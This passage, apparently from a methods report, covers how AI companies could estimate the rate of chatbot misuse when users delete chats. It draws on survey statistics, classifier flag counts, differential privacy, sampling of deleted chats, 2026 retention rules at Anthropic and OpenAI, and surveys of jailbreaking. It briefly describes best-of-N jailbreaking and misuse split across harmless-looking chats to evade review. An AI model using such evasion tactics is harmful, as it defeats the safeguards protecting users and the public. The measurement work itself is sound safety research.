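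Seven of the American polls had very strong proxies, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.86, because the pollsters had asked about party and ideology. *Applying Non-ignorable Missing Data Methods to U.S. Election Polling Data* (Andridge, 2022) reports that the method detected that the polls in Minnesota and Wisconsin had too few Trump voters, but missed the same problem in Pennsylvania. Reliable figures on the party and ideology of all likely voters were hard to find. The source Andridge chose was not available until after the election, so pollsters could not have used it to correct their forecasts.

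### What a company could use as a proxy

A company has one advantage over pollsters because it can observe every conversation as it happens. To use the method, it would have to keep some facts about each chat after deleting the text, or at least the averages of those facts for deleted and retained chats.

A chat's length and time of day are the least intrusive facts to keep, but they probably predict misuse poorly. Length could even mislead, because long chats may contain more misuse, as people persist with jailbreaks, while users may mostly delete short chats they no longer need. Length and misuse would then affect deletion in opposite directions, as with the German respondents' children.

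Account history is likely to be more informative. An earlier ban or warning, or a new account sending hundreds of messages, could indicate misuse even after the user deletes the latest chat. But account history would miss people who open a new account for each attempt, and a history based only on retained chats would show the fewest signs of misuse for the people who delete the most.

A stored classifier score is the best candidate because it reflects the chat's content. Anthropic already keeps safety scores for chats that its systems flag as violations. The method would need scores, or their average and spread, for unflagged chats too.

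To see how much the proxy matters, suppose a proxy built from length, time and account history has a correlation of 0.25 with misuse at the example service and averages 0.3 standard deviations higher in deleted chats. The estimated prevalence would be 0.46% at φ = 0, 0.51% at φ = 0.5 and 1.2% at φ = 1. If the proxy were instead a classifier score that had a correlation of 0.8 with misuse and averaged one standard deviation higher in deleted chats, the three estimates would be 0.77%, 0.96% and 1.3%.

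Both ranges include the true 1%, but they assume that scores follow a bell curve, and that assumption matters more for rare outcomes. Misuse at the example service is more than two and a half standard deviations out in the tail, while the rarest characteristic in Hammon and Zinn's test was union membership, at 13%.

### Choosing the range

One way to choose a range for how much misuse affects deletion is to compare it with the effects of things the company can observe. Suppose the odds of deletion are three times as high on the free plan as on the paid plan, and no other recorded fact makes a bigger difference. Suppose also that misuse would have to raise the odds 40-fold for prevalence to reach 2%. This gap is only weak evidence that prevalence is below 2%, because requesting malware, unlike being on the free plan, gives someone a direct reason to delete a chat.

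Researchers can also use a known error on one question to estimate the error on a similar one. *Spatiotemporal Trends in Self-Reported Mask-Wearing Behavior in the United States* had no independent figures on mask-wearing, so it used the same survey's error on vaccination and assumed the two errors were similar. A company could measure how often users delete records of misuse that its classifier flags, then apply that rate to the misuse the classifier misses. If flagged users see a warning, that rate will probably be too high.

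An earlier measurement of the same bias is better still, if the bias is stable. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, used the 2016 value of Meng's correlation between supporting Donald Trump and answering a survey to correct the same survey's 2024 figures. This reduced the typical error in Trump's estimated state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. Chooi warns that the correlation might shift in future elections, especially if the survey changes how it selects people.

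For misuse, a company should carry forward the deletion rate rather than the correlation, because the correlation changes with prevalence even when users' habits stay the same. If misuse at the example service doubled to 2% and both deletion rates stayed constant, the old d1 would give the correct 2%, but the old correlation would give only 1.6%.

The company can narrow a range by checking what its extremes imply. Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, did this for a questionnaire on anxiety and depression that 17.7% of respondents had not completed. They converted φ into the chance of not answering and found that φ = 1 would mean about 75% of people with the worst possible score had left the questionnaire incomplete. They considered this extreme and suggested 0.75 as a reasonable upper limit. At the example service, a d1 of 95%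 would mean that 72% of all deleted chats were misuse and that users deleted only about 3% of ordinary chats. Good evidence that people delete around 10% of ordinary chats would rule out a d1 of 95%.

Where measurements are lacking, a company could ask people who investigate fraud or study jailbreak forums to estimate d1. Each would privately give a lowest, highest and most likely value, with reasons, and could revise these after reading the others' reasons. None of them would have seen the deleted chats, so their agreement could reflect only a shared guess.

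Averaging over the experts' range can also give the top end a lot of influence. If every deletion rate from 40% to 90% is equally likely, the average prevalence is 1.4%, and the chance that misuse exceeds 2% is one in five. Extending the range to 95% raises the average to 1.8%, but the median rises only from 1.1% to 1.2%. The median and the full range are therefore safer to report than the average.

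### Ranges chosen for convenience

Analysts can get very different answers from the same records depending on the range of deletion rates they assume. For the example service, assuming rates of 40% to 60% gives an estimated misuse rate between 0.67% and 1%, while assuming 80% to 95% gives one between 2% and 8%. Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, observe that researchers rarely discuss how to quantify selection bias in sensitivity analyses. Readers may therefore have little basis for judging the chosen range.

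The best reply to this objection is to fix the range in advance. Before labelling any chats, the company would publish the range for d1, the reasons for it, and the claim it intends to test. For a claim about a new safeguard, it would also state how much d1 might have changed. This would prevent it from choosing a range to fit the results. But a company that has measured its misuse for years can often guess the next retained rate and choose a convenient range beforehand, so it would be better for outsiders to set the range. The tipping point is harder to manipulate because it does not depend on the range, and for the 2% claim it is 80%.

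A range of deletion rates fixed in advance can still be wrong, and it should be wide because there is so little evidence about chatbot users. Organised abusers on Twitter deleted nearly all their posts, so an upper limit below 90% would be hard to defend for a service that attracts professional fraud. A range of 40% to 90% gives a prevalence of 0.67% to 4%. The company could then say that misuse is below 5%, but not that it is below 2%. The 5% claim would be false only if users deleted at least 92% of the misuse.

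## Recording misuse before it can be erased

Selection models, bounds and sensitivity analyses are ways to compensate for records that no longer exist. A company can avoid much of this problem by recording information about each conversation while it still has the text. It could count misuse as it happens, keep a classifier's score after erasing the chat, or have reviewers read a random sample of the chats that users delete before it erases them from its servers.

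### Counting at the time of use

A company that runs a safety classifier on live traffic could store only two running totals, one of all conversations and one of those the classifier flags. Deleting conversations would not change these totals, because the classifier runs before anyone can delete anything. At the example service, a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate would flag 900 of the 1,000 misuse conversations and 495 of the 99,000 benign ones, or 1.395% of the total. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives an estimated misuse rate of (1.395% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 1%.

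Counting flagged conversations would take little extra computing where such classifiers already run. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, for instance, real-time classifiers apply to all traffic on its most capable models, including that of customers with zero data retention. The company would need to store one extra mark for each open conversation, so that a chat flagged at its third message and again at its tenth counts once.

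Classifier error is now the main weakness in the estimate. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would require people to check about 76,000 benign chats. Checking flagged chats takes less work. If reviewers read 500 of the 1,395 flagged chats soon after the classifier flagged them, they would confirm about 323 as misuse. Detected misuse would then be about 0.9% of conversations, give or take 0.05 percentage points. Dividing by the detection rate gives an estimate of 1% for all misuse, but the detection rate still has to come from a test set.

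If the company keeps only a count, it also can't redo the count later. Suppose it discovers in March that its classifier had been missing a new kind of phishing request. It can't correct the figures for January because it no longer has the text. When it replaces the classifier, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a while to keep the figures comparable.

Even an anonymous count can identify someone if it is small enough. If a report lists one flagged conversation about explosives at a small college, a suspicious colleague might be able to work out who was involved. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe using to find coordinated abuse, withholds small groups and instructs a language model to leave out personal details. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call these protections heuristic because they depend on how well the model follows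 its instructions. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's rich text descriptions make formal privacy guarantees difficult.

Urania, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, uses differential privacy. A published result is differentially private if adding or removing any one conversation changes the probability of each possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. A company can make a count differentially private by adding random noise to it, and a noisy count is all it needs to estimate a misuse rate. Urania also writes summaries of what people talk about. To do this, it adds noise to the size of each group of conversations, skips groups that appear too small, and describes the rest using only common keywords.

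The noise reduces accuracy very little. With ε at 0.1, any one conversation can make a given result at most about 11% more likely, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 conversations, or 0.014 percentage points at the example service. The noise would matter more for rare kinds of misuse, because nobody could distinguish five requests for help with a bioweapon from none.

Protecting a whole account takes more noise than protecting one conversation. If the company counted up to 50 flagged conversations per account, the noise would be 50 times as large, or 0.7 points at the example service, which would make the estimate useless. The same noise in the count would barely affect the estimate at a service with 100 million conversations. Privacy losses also add up when a company publishes several figures about the same conversations, so it would have to choose which breakdowns to publish.

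### Keeping the score after the text is gone

Counting misuse at the time of use gives its prevalence but not the misuse deletion rate. To measure both, a company can store the classifier's score with each chat and, when it erases the text, keep the score and a note of how the chat came to be erased.

At the example service, the classifier would have flagged 5.6% of the chats that users later deleted and 0.9% of those they kept. Correcting for classifier error gives misuse rates of 5.7% and 0.447%, which means that users deleted 600 of the 1,000 misuse conversations, a misuse deletion rate of 60%. In a sensitivity analysis, that rate can only be assumed. The calculation requires the classifier's error rates to be the same on deleted and kept chats.

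Anthropic already does something close to this for some business customers, keeping its safety classifiers' results to enforce its rules even where it has agreed not to store inputs and outputs. Its wording for consumers has become narrower. In 2024, Anthropic kept safety scores from all products for seven years, but it now says the seven-year period for consumer chats applies to those its systems have flagged. An analyst with only the flagged chats and a total count could still calculate a flag rate, but could not later lower the classifier's threshold to look for misuse in chats that had scored below it.

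Keeping flags after users delete their chats harms the users whom the classifier wrongly flags. At the example service, 495 of the 1,395 flags are false alarms. A novelist who was flagged for asking about poisons and then deleted the chat would have the flag on their account for years, and the text that could clear them would be gone.

A company that only wants to estimate the share of conversations that are misuse doesn't need to keep a chat's score after the user deletes the chat. Before erasing the score, it could add one to a running total of either "deleted and flagged" or "deleted and not flagged" chats. This would preserve everything needed for the calculation above. The company could no longer see, for example, that one account had deleted 40 flagged chats, but that information is useful for enforcement, not for estimating the share.

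### Reading a random sample of deleted chats

Neither of these methods can show what the classifier missed. To find that, a more accurate reviewer, human or automated, has to examine deleted chats while the company still has them, usually within 30 days of deletion for ChatGPT and Claude.

Survey statisticians have a long-established method for this. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz considered a survey that mails out questionnaires and gets only some of them back. Interviewing everyone who failed to reply would be too expensive, so they proposed interviewing a random subsample and letting its answers stand for all the non-respondents. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator*, give the formula:

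estimate = (n1 × y1 + n2 × y2) / n

Here n is the size of the original sample, n1 is the number who replied, and n2 is the number who didn't. The average answer is y1 among those who replied and y2 among the h non-respondents whom interviewers visited.

The estimate is unbiased because both stages are random. For any given mailing, the subsample's average is an unbiased estimate of the average among all n2 non-respondents, so the whole expression is an unbiased estimate for the full sample of n people. That sample in turn gives an unbiased estimate for the population. This holds whatever people's reasons for not responding, even if they all stayed silent because of the answer they would have given.

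Its variance has one part for each stage:

variance = (1/n − 1/N) × S² + (n2/h − 1) × (N2/N) × S2²/n

N is the size of the population, and N2 is the number of people in it who would not reply. S² is the variance of the answers in the whole population, and S2² is the variance among non-respondents. The first part is the ordinary error of a random sample. The second part comes from interviewing only some of the non-respondents, and it is zero if h equals n2.

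Here, deleted chats correspond to unanswered questionnaires. Suppose the example service has correctly labelled all its surviving chats, 0.447% of which are misuse, and reviewers read 2,000 of the 10,500 deleted ones, as in the earlier example of the chats OpenAI kept for the lawsuit. If 5.7% of those 2,000 are misuse, the estimated misuse rate across all chats is (89,500 × 0.447% + 10,500 × 5.7%) / 100,000, or about 1%.

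The first part of the variance is zero, since the original sample is the whole population. In the second part, n2/h is 5.25, N2/N is 0.105 and S2² is 0.057 × 0.943, or 0.054. The standard error is 0.05 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is ±0.1 points. With no review and no assumptions, the bounds for the same service were 0.4% and 10.9%.

The table shows how precision changes with the number of deleted chats that reviewers read, and how many of those chats would involve no misuse.

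| Deleted chats reviewed | Benign chats among them | Margin on the prevalence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 189 | ±0.33 |
| 500 | 471 | ±0.21 |
| 2,000 | 1,886 | ±0.10 |
| 5,000 | 4,714 | ±0.05 |

If reviewers labelled 10,000 of the surviving chats instead of all 89,500, the margin of error with 2,000 deleted chats would grow from ±0.10 to ±0.15.

A larger service would hardly need a larger sample. With 100 million conversations and the same deletion habits, sampling 2,000 deleted chats would still give a precision of about ±0.1 points. The chance that a reviewer would read any particular deleted chat would be about 1 in 5,000, compared with nearly 1 in 5 at the example service.

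Stored scores make the review more efficient by letting reviewers sample flagged and unflagged chats separately. The classifier would have flagged about 590 of the 10,500 deleted chats. Reading 300 of those and 700 of the unflagged ones, then weighting each group by its size, would give a margin of error of about ±0.06 points from half as many chats. It would also show the classifier's error rates on deleted chats, which tests on surviving chats cannot measure.

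Survey researchers still use this approach. In one design from *Sample Designs and Estimators for Multimode Surveys with Face-to-Face Data Collection* (2023), they follow up every non-respondent in a random subset of areas. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to review every deleted chat from a random set of accounts. Reviewers would then see how one person's chats relate to each other. However, because chats from the same account tend to be alike, they would need to read more chats to get the same precision as sampling chats individually.

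When a user deletes a chat, the company should decide at random, at that moment, whether to set it aside. If it waited until the end of the month, most of Gemini's temporary chats, which last 72 hours, would be gone. Letting users refuse review would also bring back some of the original problem. If 10% of deleted chats were exempt, the bounds would again be 1.05 points apart, even if all other chats were labelled.

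### What would still go uncounted

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially about intent. A request for a convincing imitation of a bank's email could come from a fraudster or from someone who trains bank staff to spot fraud, and the two requests may look the same.

Some misuse isn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request until one gets through. Espionage and data extortion campaigns can also consist of many requests that seem ordinary on their own. If a user of the example service split an attack into 50 harmless-looking chats, reviewers who read each chat separately would correctly label all 50 as benign.

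Counting such campaigns requires linking conversations across time and sometimes across accounts, which means storing text or detailed summaries for a while. It also requires choosing a unit, because a campaign spread over 50 chats could count as 1 case or 50.

Reviewers can't examine traffic that the company never stores, although a live classifier can count it. Suppose the example service also had 25,000 conversations from customers with zero data retention, and no classifier ran on them. Even if the company counted misuse perfectly in all its other conversations, the prevalence across all 125,000 could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%.

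### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both changed how they monitor business customers who had arranged for their data not to be stored. The changes were meant to catch misuse, and they differ in whether they could also be used to estimate how common it is.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs from its "Mythos-class" models, initially Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The rule changed retention only for organisations that had zero data retention, since Anthropic was already storing consumer chats. Anthropic says it needs to keep requests temporarily so that its systems can analyse them together and detect attacks spread over many requests.

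The rule makes a proper estimate possible in principle, because text that used to be deleted immediately is now kept for a month, but access to that text is limited. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no staff can read retained conversations by default, and human review happens only through controlled routes, such as when an automated system flags a chat. Reviewers who see only flagged chats can establish only a minimum number of misuse cases. At the example service, they could confirm the 900 cases the classifier caught but would not see the 100 it missed. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data also stays in that provider's environment.

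Anthropic could avoid this problem by having a more capable model grade a random sample of unflagged chats without any person reading them. Its automated systems already assess the retained data, but the company has not published a misuse rate from that work.

Many customers objected to the rule, especially in regulated industries. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative that the company had designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags directly to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review the flags. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who keep the data in their own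 cloud account pay for the storage.

The alternative protects privacy better but makes misuse harder to measure. Each customer's staff decide whether a flag was correct, but they see only their own company's cases, and the announcement doesn't mention any arrangement for reporting the results back. Anthropic could collect a total from every customer, optionally with noise added, but the system as described produces only alerts.

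Meanwhile, some traffic again leaves no stored text. Eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications until the new system is available to them. As of late November 2026, Anthropic described this exception as temporary and kept the 30-day minimum retention period as the default for everyone else.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the company's own system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. OpenAI's existing safety checks for customers with zero data retention examined each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions, such as someone repeatedly probing the safeguards or coordinating several accounts. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only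 the customer holds.

When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text, for example to appeal. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material remain an exception. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the system excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, so it doesn't cover chats that ordinary users delete.

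OpenAI could estimate the prevalence of misuse from its alerts if it also knew how many conversations the system had examined and how often the system was wrong. It can't measure the error rate by reading chats. Estimating it from appeals would be misleading, because customers will mostly share text that shows an alert was mistaken and have no reason to send in misuse that the system missed.

By November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed related arrangements for customers after OpenAI has withdrawn their access to zero data retention for particular models. In one, OpenAI stores encrypted logs on its infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. In another, called Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep and read only content that its classifiers have flagged.

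The documentation also describes the closest thing to a sample of unflagged traffic that either company mentions. OpenAI may retain flagged content "and a sample of requests" from its Decisions API, a service for developers, for automated safety review. If the sample is random and OpenAI knows what fraction of requests it covers, it could support an estimate much like Hansen and Hurwitz's, with a model in place of the interviewers.

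| Arrangement | Who can read the text | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Approved Anthropic staff, mainly for flagged chats | Confirmed alerts; a prevalence if Anthropic also graded a random sample |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Alerts, which the customer checks |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | The customer | Alerts by category and severity |
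| OpenAI, Private Retention | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Alerts; a prevalence if automated review covered a random sample |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI staff, for flagged content | Confirmed alerts |

Better technology could make it easier to count misuse while preserving secrecy. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali proposed using confidential computing, which processes data in a part of the hardware that the operator can't inspect, and remote attestation, which proves what software is running there. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that works on such systems. A classifier could run in this sealed environment and release only a noisy total, and an auditor could verify that it did nothing else. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates also complicate measurement, because the error rates must be measured again for every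 new version of the classifier.

### The case for letting deleted mean deleted

Recording chats raises a privacy objection, since people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and abuse, often because they don't want to tell a person. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language-model systems, argues that research has concentrated on models memorising training data and neglected more direct dangers, including leaks of full transcripts when a provider is compromised or users did not understand what they had consented to. The transcripts may end up in legal proceedings or with criminals.

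A company can't reliably promise to keep text for a fixed time and a single purpose. The 2025 court order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations mostly affected people who had nothing to do with the *New York Times* lawsuit. Records kept to count misuse would be just as available to another court, the police, or later management with other uses for them, and only deleting the text would prevent this.

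The burden also falls mainly on innocent people. At the example service, 94% of deleted chats are benign, so reviewers would read more than 16 innocent ones for each case of misuse, all of which users had asked the company to erase. Someone who suspects that a stranger might read about their miscarriage may not ask the question at all, and that loss would not appear in any misuse statistic. Some businesses would also have a legal objection, because rules restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

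Noisy counts answer part of this objection, because they prevent a published figure from revealing whether any particular conversation took place. But the guarantee covers only what the company releases, as Liu and colleagues make clear about Urania. The company still has to process the text, and differential privacy doesn't limit what its staff could read or a hacker could steal while the text exists.

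A company can hold less deleted text by keeping it for a shorter time. A running count of misuse needs the text only while the classifier reads it. A review of deleted chats could finish within three days, and if the company then erased them, it would hold about a tenth as much deleted text at any time as under a 30-day window. The company would then miss patterns that develop over weeks.

If the only goal is to estimate how common misuse is, the privacy objection to keeping everything is decisive, because a sample of a couple of thousand deleted chats is enough even for a very large service. A model could grade most of that sample. Anthropic and OpenAI justify broader retention by the need to detect campaigns, and that justification depends on how many campaigns the retention catches. The privacy objection to keeping a noisy count of classifier flags is much weaker, because the classifiers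 are already running.

### Misusers who go elsewhere

Keeping better records could change the behaviour being recorded. A fraudster who learns that a company samples deleted chats can switch to another service, or download a model and run it privately so that no company records the chats.

Suppose half of the 1,000 misuse conversations at the example service move to privately run models. A perfect count would then find 500 cases among 99,500 conversations, or 0.5%. That figure is accurate for the service, but total misuse hasn't changed. If the company had previously published its retained rate of 0.447%, its reported rate would even rise slightly, because the better method would add more to the rate than the departures took away.

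Misusers might be able to avoid Anthropic's 30-day rule without switching to another company. The rule covers only the models on Anthropic's list, and customers with zero data retention can keep using earlier Claude models under their old terms. Some misuse could therefore move from the newest models to older ones, which would lower the misuse rate for the newest models alone.

Innocent users also move away from services that retain data. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of concerns about data retention, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. If the example service lost 10,000 benign conversations and the amount of misuse stayed the same, the prevalence of misuse would rise from 1% to 1.1%.

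No company has published evidence of how many misusers its retention rules drive away. A company could look for it by starting to count flags well before announcing a new rule, then checking whether accounts with earlier flags leave more often than others afterwards. This would show that misusers had left, but not where they went. Some may have given up or switched to a weaker model that helps them less, in which case the rule would have done some good. The company's own records can't distinguish these people from those who carried on as before with another model.

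Misusers' incentive to leave probably depends on how misuse is recorded. Anonymous counts give them little reason to worry, since the counts can't be traced to an account. Scores that stay on an account for years, or a person reading the chat, are more threatening. This is another advantage of measuring misuse by counting it at the time of use.

### Figures that would let outsiders correct a rate

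Companies now publish far too little data. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but this isn't the share of bans that were mistaken, because users appealed only 3.5% of the bans. The bans also include people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The report doesn't give the share of conversations that were flagged or deleted.

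An outsider could correct a company's misuse rate with three kinds of figures. The first is the share of chats missing from the analysed records, broken down by how they went missing. The second is the share that the classifier flagged at the time of use, for each group of missing chats and for the chats that remain. The third is the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates. The table shows what the example service might publish if its 10,500 missing chats had gone missing in three ways, and what a reader could calculate using a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

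| What happened to the chat | Share of all conversations | Flagged at the time of use | Misuse rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 89.5% | 0.90% | 0.45% |
| Deleted by the user | 6% | 4.08% | 4% |
| Temporary chat, expired | 4% | 7.44% | 7.75% |
| Removed by the company | 0.5% | 9.45% | 10% |

Multiplying each corrected rate by its share of conversations and adding the results gives an overall misuse rate of 1%. By the same figures, 60% of misuse is missing from the records, and temporary chats account for about half of the missing cases.

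The company should measure the classifier's error rates on deleted chats as well as kept ones. If the false-alarm rate on deleted benign chats were 1.5% and a reader assumed it was 0.5%, the reader would estimate prevalence at 1.1%. Reviewing a small random sample of deleted chats once or twice a year would be enough to catch a difference of that size. The company should also publish how much of its traffic it never stores and, if a classifier examined that traffic, what share was flagged.

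## Surveys and other measures that do not need the logs

Until companies publish figures like these, outsiders have to look for evidence that misusers can't erase by deleting a chat. They can ask people what they have done, compare lists of known misusers, or count victims and reported incidents.

### How many people have tried a jailbreak

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, after screening 3,270 adults who closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The survey took place in June and July 2024. By February 2026, about half of US adults used chatbots, substantially more than in summer 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans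 and AI 2026* (2026).

Grosse and Ebert report that 28% of their sample had intentionally jailbroken a chatbot, but their questions didn't use the word "jailbreak". They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. Of about 834 people who answered, 351 said yes. They then asked those 351 whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had at first refused. 114 said they had done so once and 117 said several times. These 231 people are 28% of the 834, or 25% of all 906 participants.

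This wording includes some people who did nothing wrong. One respondent was writing a book that contained a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. But the survey missed anyone whose jailbreak worked the first time, because people who had never seen a refusal didn't get the second question. Of the 231 jailbreakers, 168 were men. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information were about equally common motives. Someone who wanted working malware would presumably have chosen the last of these, but so might someone who was only curious, so the answers can't be used to tell the two apart.

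### From people to conversations

The 28% is the share of people who had ever tried something, while a misuse rate is usually the share of conversations in a fixed period. Someone who tried once in a year and a half of daily use counts toward the first figure but adds almost nothing to the second.

Converting the share of users who tried a jailbreak into the share of conversations that contain an attempt requires assumptions about how often people use chatbots and how often they try jailbreaks. Suppose 1,000 users each have 250 conversations a year, and 280 of them tried a jailbreak that year. Half of the 280 tried in one conversation, and the other half tried "several times", which we assume means in ten conversations. That makes 1,540 conversations out of 250,000, or 0.6%. If "several times" meant three conversations, the rate would be 0.2%, and if it meant 50, the rate would be 2.9%. Grosse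 and Ebert didn't ask for a number, so their survey is compatible with all three rates.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of Prolific workers who use AI to answer the surveys they are paid to complete, and the share of submissions made with its help. Some of this use breaks the survey's rules, though the researchers usually didn't know what the rules were. They took ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users and matched them to the same workers' 712,930 Prolific submissions. While 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, only 1% of the submissions were assisted. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

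If jailbreaking is as concentrated as this, a survey of a few hundred people could easily miss the few who do most of it. A donated history would probably also lack any chats the worker had already deleted. However, the workers had donated their histories for an unrelated study, months before the researchers asked for their Prolific records, so they had no particular reason to delete these chats first.

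### Questions that hide the answer

People who delete chats to hide misuse may also lie about it in a survey. Researchers sometimes word questions to make honest answers easier. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) asked students how often they had cheated, not whether they had, and also asked whether they knew someone who had cheated. Answers about other people are hard to turn into a rate, since 30 students might all be thinking of the same person.

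In *Randomized Response*, Warner (1965) proposed protecting respondents by randomizing which statement they respond to. In a survey of AI misuse, each person would privately use a spinner or similar device to pick one of two statements: "I have misused a chatbot", with a 75% chance, or "I have never misused a chatbot", with a 25% chance. The person would say only "true" or "false", so the interviewer would never learn which statement the answer refers to.

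If π is the share of people who have misused a chatbot, then

share answering "true" = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π)

so π = (share answering "true" − 0.25) / 0.5. This has the same form as the Rogan–Gladen correction for classifier errors, with a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Here the researcher knows both rates exactly, because the spinner sets them.

Suppose the true rate is 2%. Then 26% of people should answer "true", and only about 6% of those people are misusers, so the answer incriminates nobody. But this protection makes the estimate very imprecise. With 2,000 respondents, the standard error is

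√(0.26 × 0.74 / 2,000) / 0.5 = 1.96 percentage points

which is about as large as the rate itself. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −2% to 6%. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a standard error of 0.31 points, and Warner's design would need about 79,000 respondents to match it.

A list experiment hides each respondent's answer in a total. Half of the respondents see a few harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same statements plus the sensitive one. If the average is 1.20 in the first group and 1.34 in the second, the sensitive statement is true of about 14% of people. Respondents lose this protection if all of the statements are true of them, or none are, because the total then reveals their answer.

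Sehgal and colleagues used this method with 1,996 Prolific workers, each of whom answered two lists. They estimated that 14.2% had ever used AI on a study, with a 95% interval of 9.7% to 18.7%. Among 504 workers who were asked directly, 11.3% said they had. An interval that wide would be of little use for measuring a behaviour with a true rate of 2%.

### Checking the answers against behaviour

Researchers have occasionally been able to compare such answers with the truth. In 2011, voters in Mississippi rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, interviewed voters from that election in 19 counties and compared their answers with the official count. Direct questioning underestimated the "no" vote, by more than 20 percentage points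 in most counties. A list experiment came closer, and randomised response came closer still.

The result is encouraging, but the behaviour was so common (64% had voted "no" in the median county) that an error of a few points did little harm. The researchers also knew only the county totals, so they couldn't tell whether an accurate estimate came from honest answers or from mistakes that cancelled out.

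Höglinger and Jann (2018) could separate the two in *More is not always better*. They gave about 6,000 online workers a dice game with a $2 prize and a chance to cheat, then asked whether they had been honest. In one version, players won by predicting the roll, and nobody else could see their prediction. Only one player in six should have won by chance, so the researchers could use the extra wins to calculate that about a quarter had cheated.

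When asked directly, only 10% of the cheaters in that game admitted cheating. Two forms of randomised response did not do significantly better. A third form, the crosswise model, gives people a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and asks only whether their two answers are the same. With it, nearly 30% of the cheaters admitted cheating, but so did about 11% of the honest players, probably because some misunderstood the instructions.

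False admissions like these would make an estimate of a rare behaviour far too high. If 2% of people had misused a chatbot, and the crosswise model worked as it did in the dice game, the estimate would be about 11%, nearly all of it from innocent people. *Nothing but the truth?* also notes that false positives inflate the model's estimates especially when the true rate is zero or very low.

Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, defend the crosswise model and report evidence that its higher estimates don't come only from people answering at random. But in both that model and Warner's design, people who answer at random look like a group in which half are misusers. If 5% of respondents answered at random, a true rate of 2% would become an estimate of 4.4%.

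The Prolific study suggests that surveys can also miss behaviour that people have little reason to hide. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, the share found in the donated histories of similar users, at least 43% of all the workers surveyed should have said so. Only 11% did when asked directly, and the list experiment gave an estimate that was not much higher. Some workers had probably forgotten, since the donors had made about 1,750 submissions each and many had used ChatGPT on only a few. The donors were also experienced workers, who had had more opportunities to use ChatGPT on a study.

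### Two lists of misusers

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a hidden population without questioning anyone. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish there are by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish are in the next. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the same idea for two factory inspectors, who find some of the same defects and some that the other misses.

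Suppose a company has two ways of detecting misusers, a review of stored chats and a monthly scan of account histories. The review finds 400 people and the scan finds 300, with 60 on both lists. The scan therefore caught 60 of the 400 people whom the review had found, or 15%. If it catches 15% of all misusers, its 300 are 15% of the total:

estimated total = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The two lists contain only 640 different people, so the method implies that another 1,360 went undetected. The margin of error from chance is about ±400.

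The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. If staff pass names from the review to the scan and the overlap rises to 120, the estimate falls to 1,000. If the company bans people as soon as the review finds them, the scan will catch fewer of them, and an overlap of 30 would raise the estimate to 4,000.

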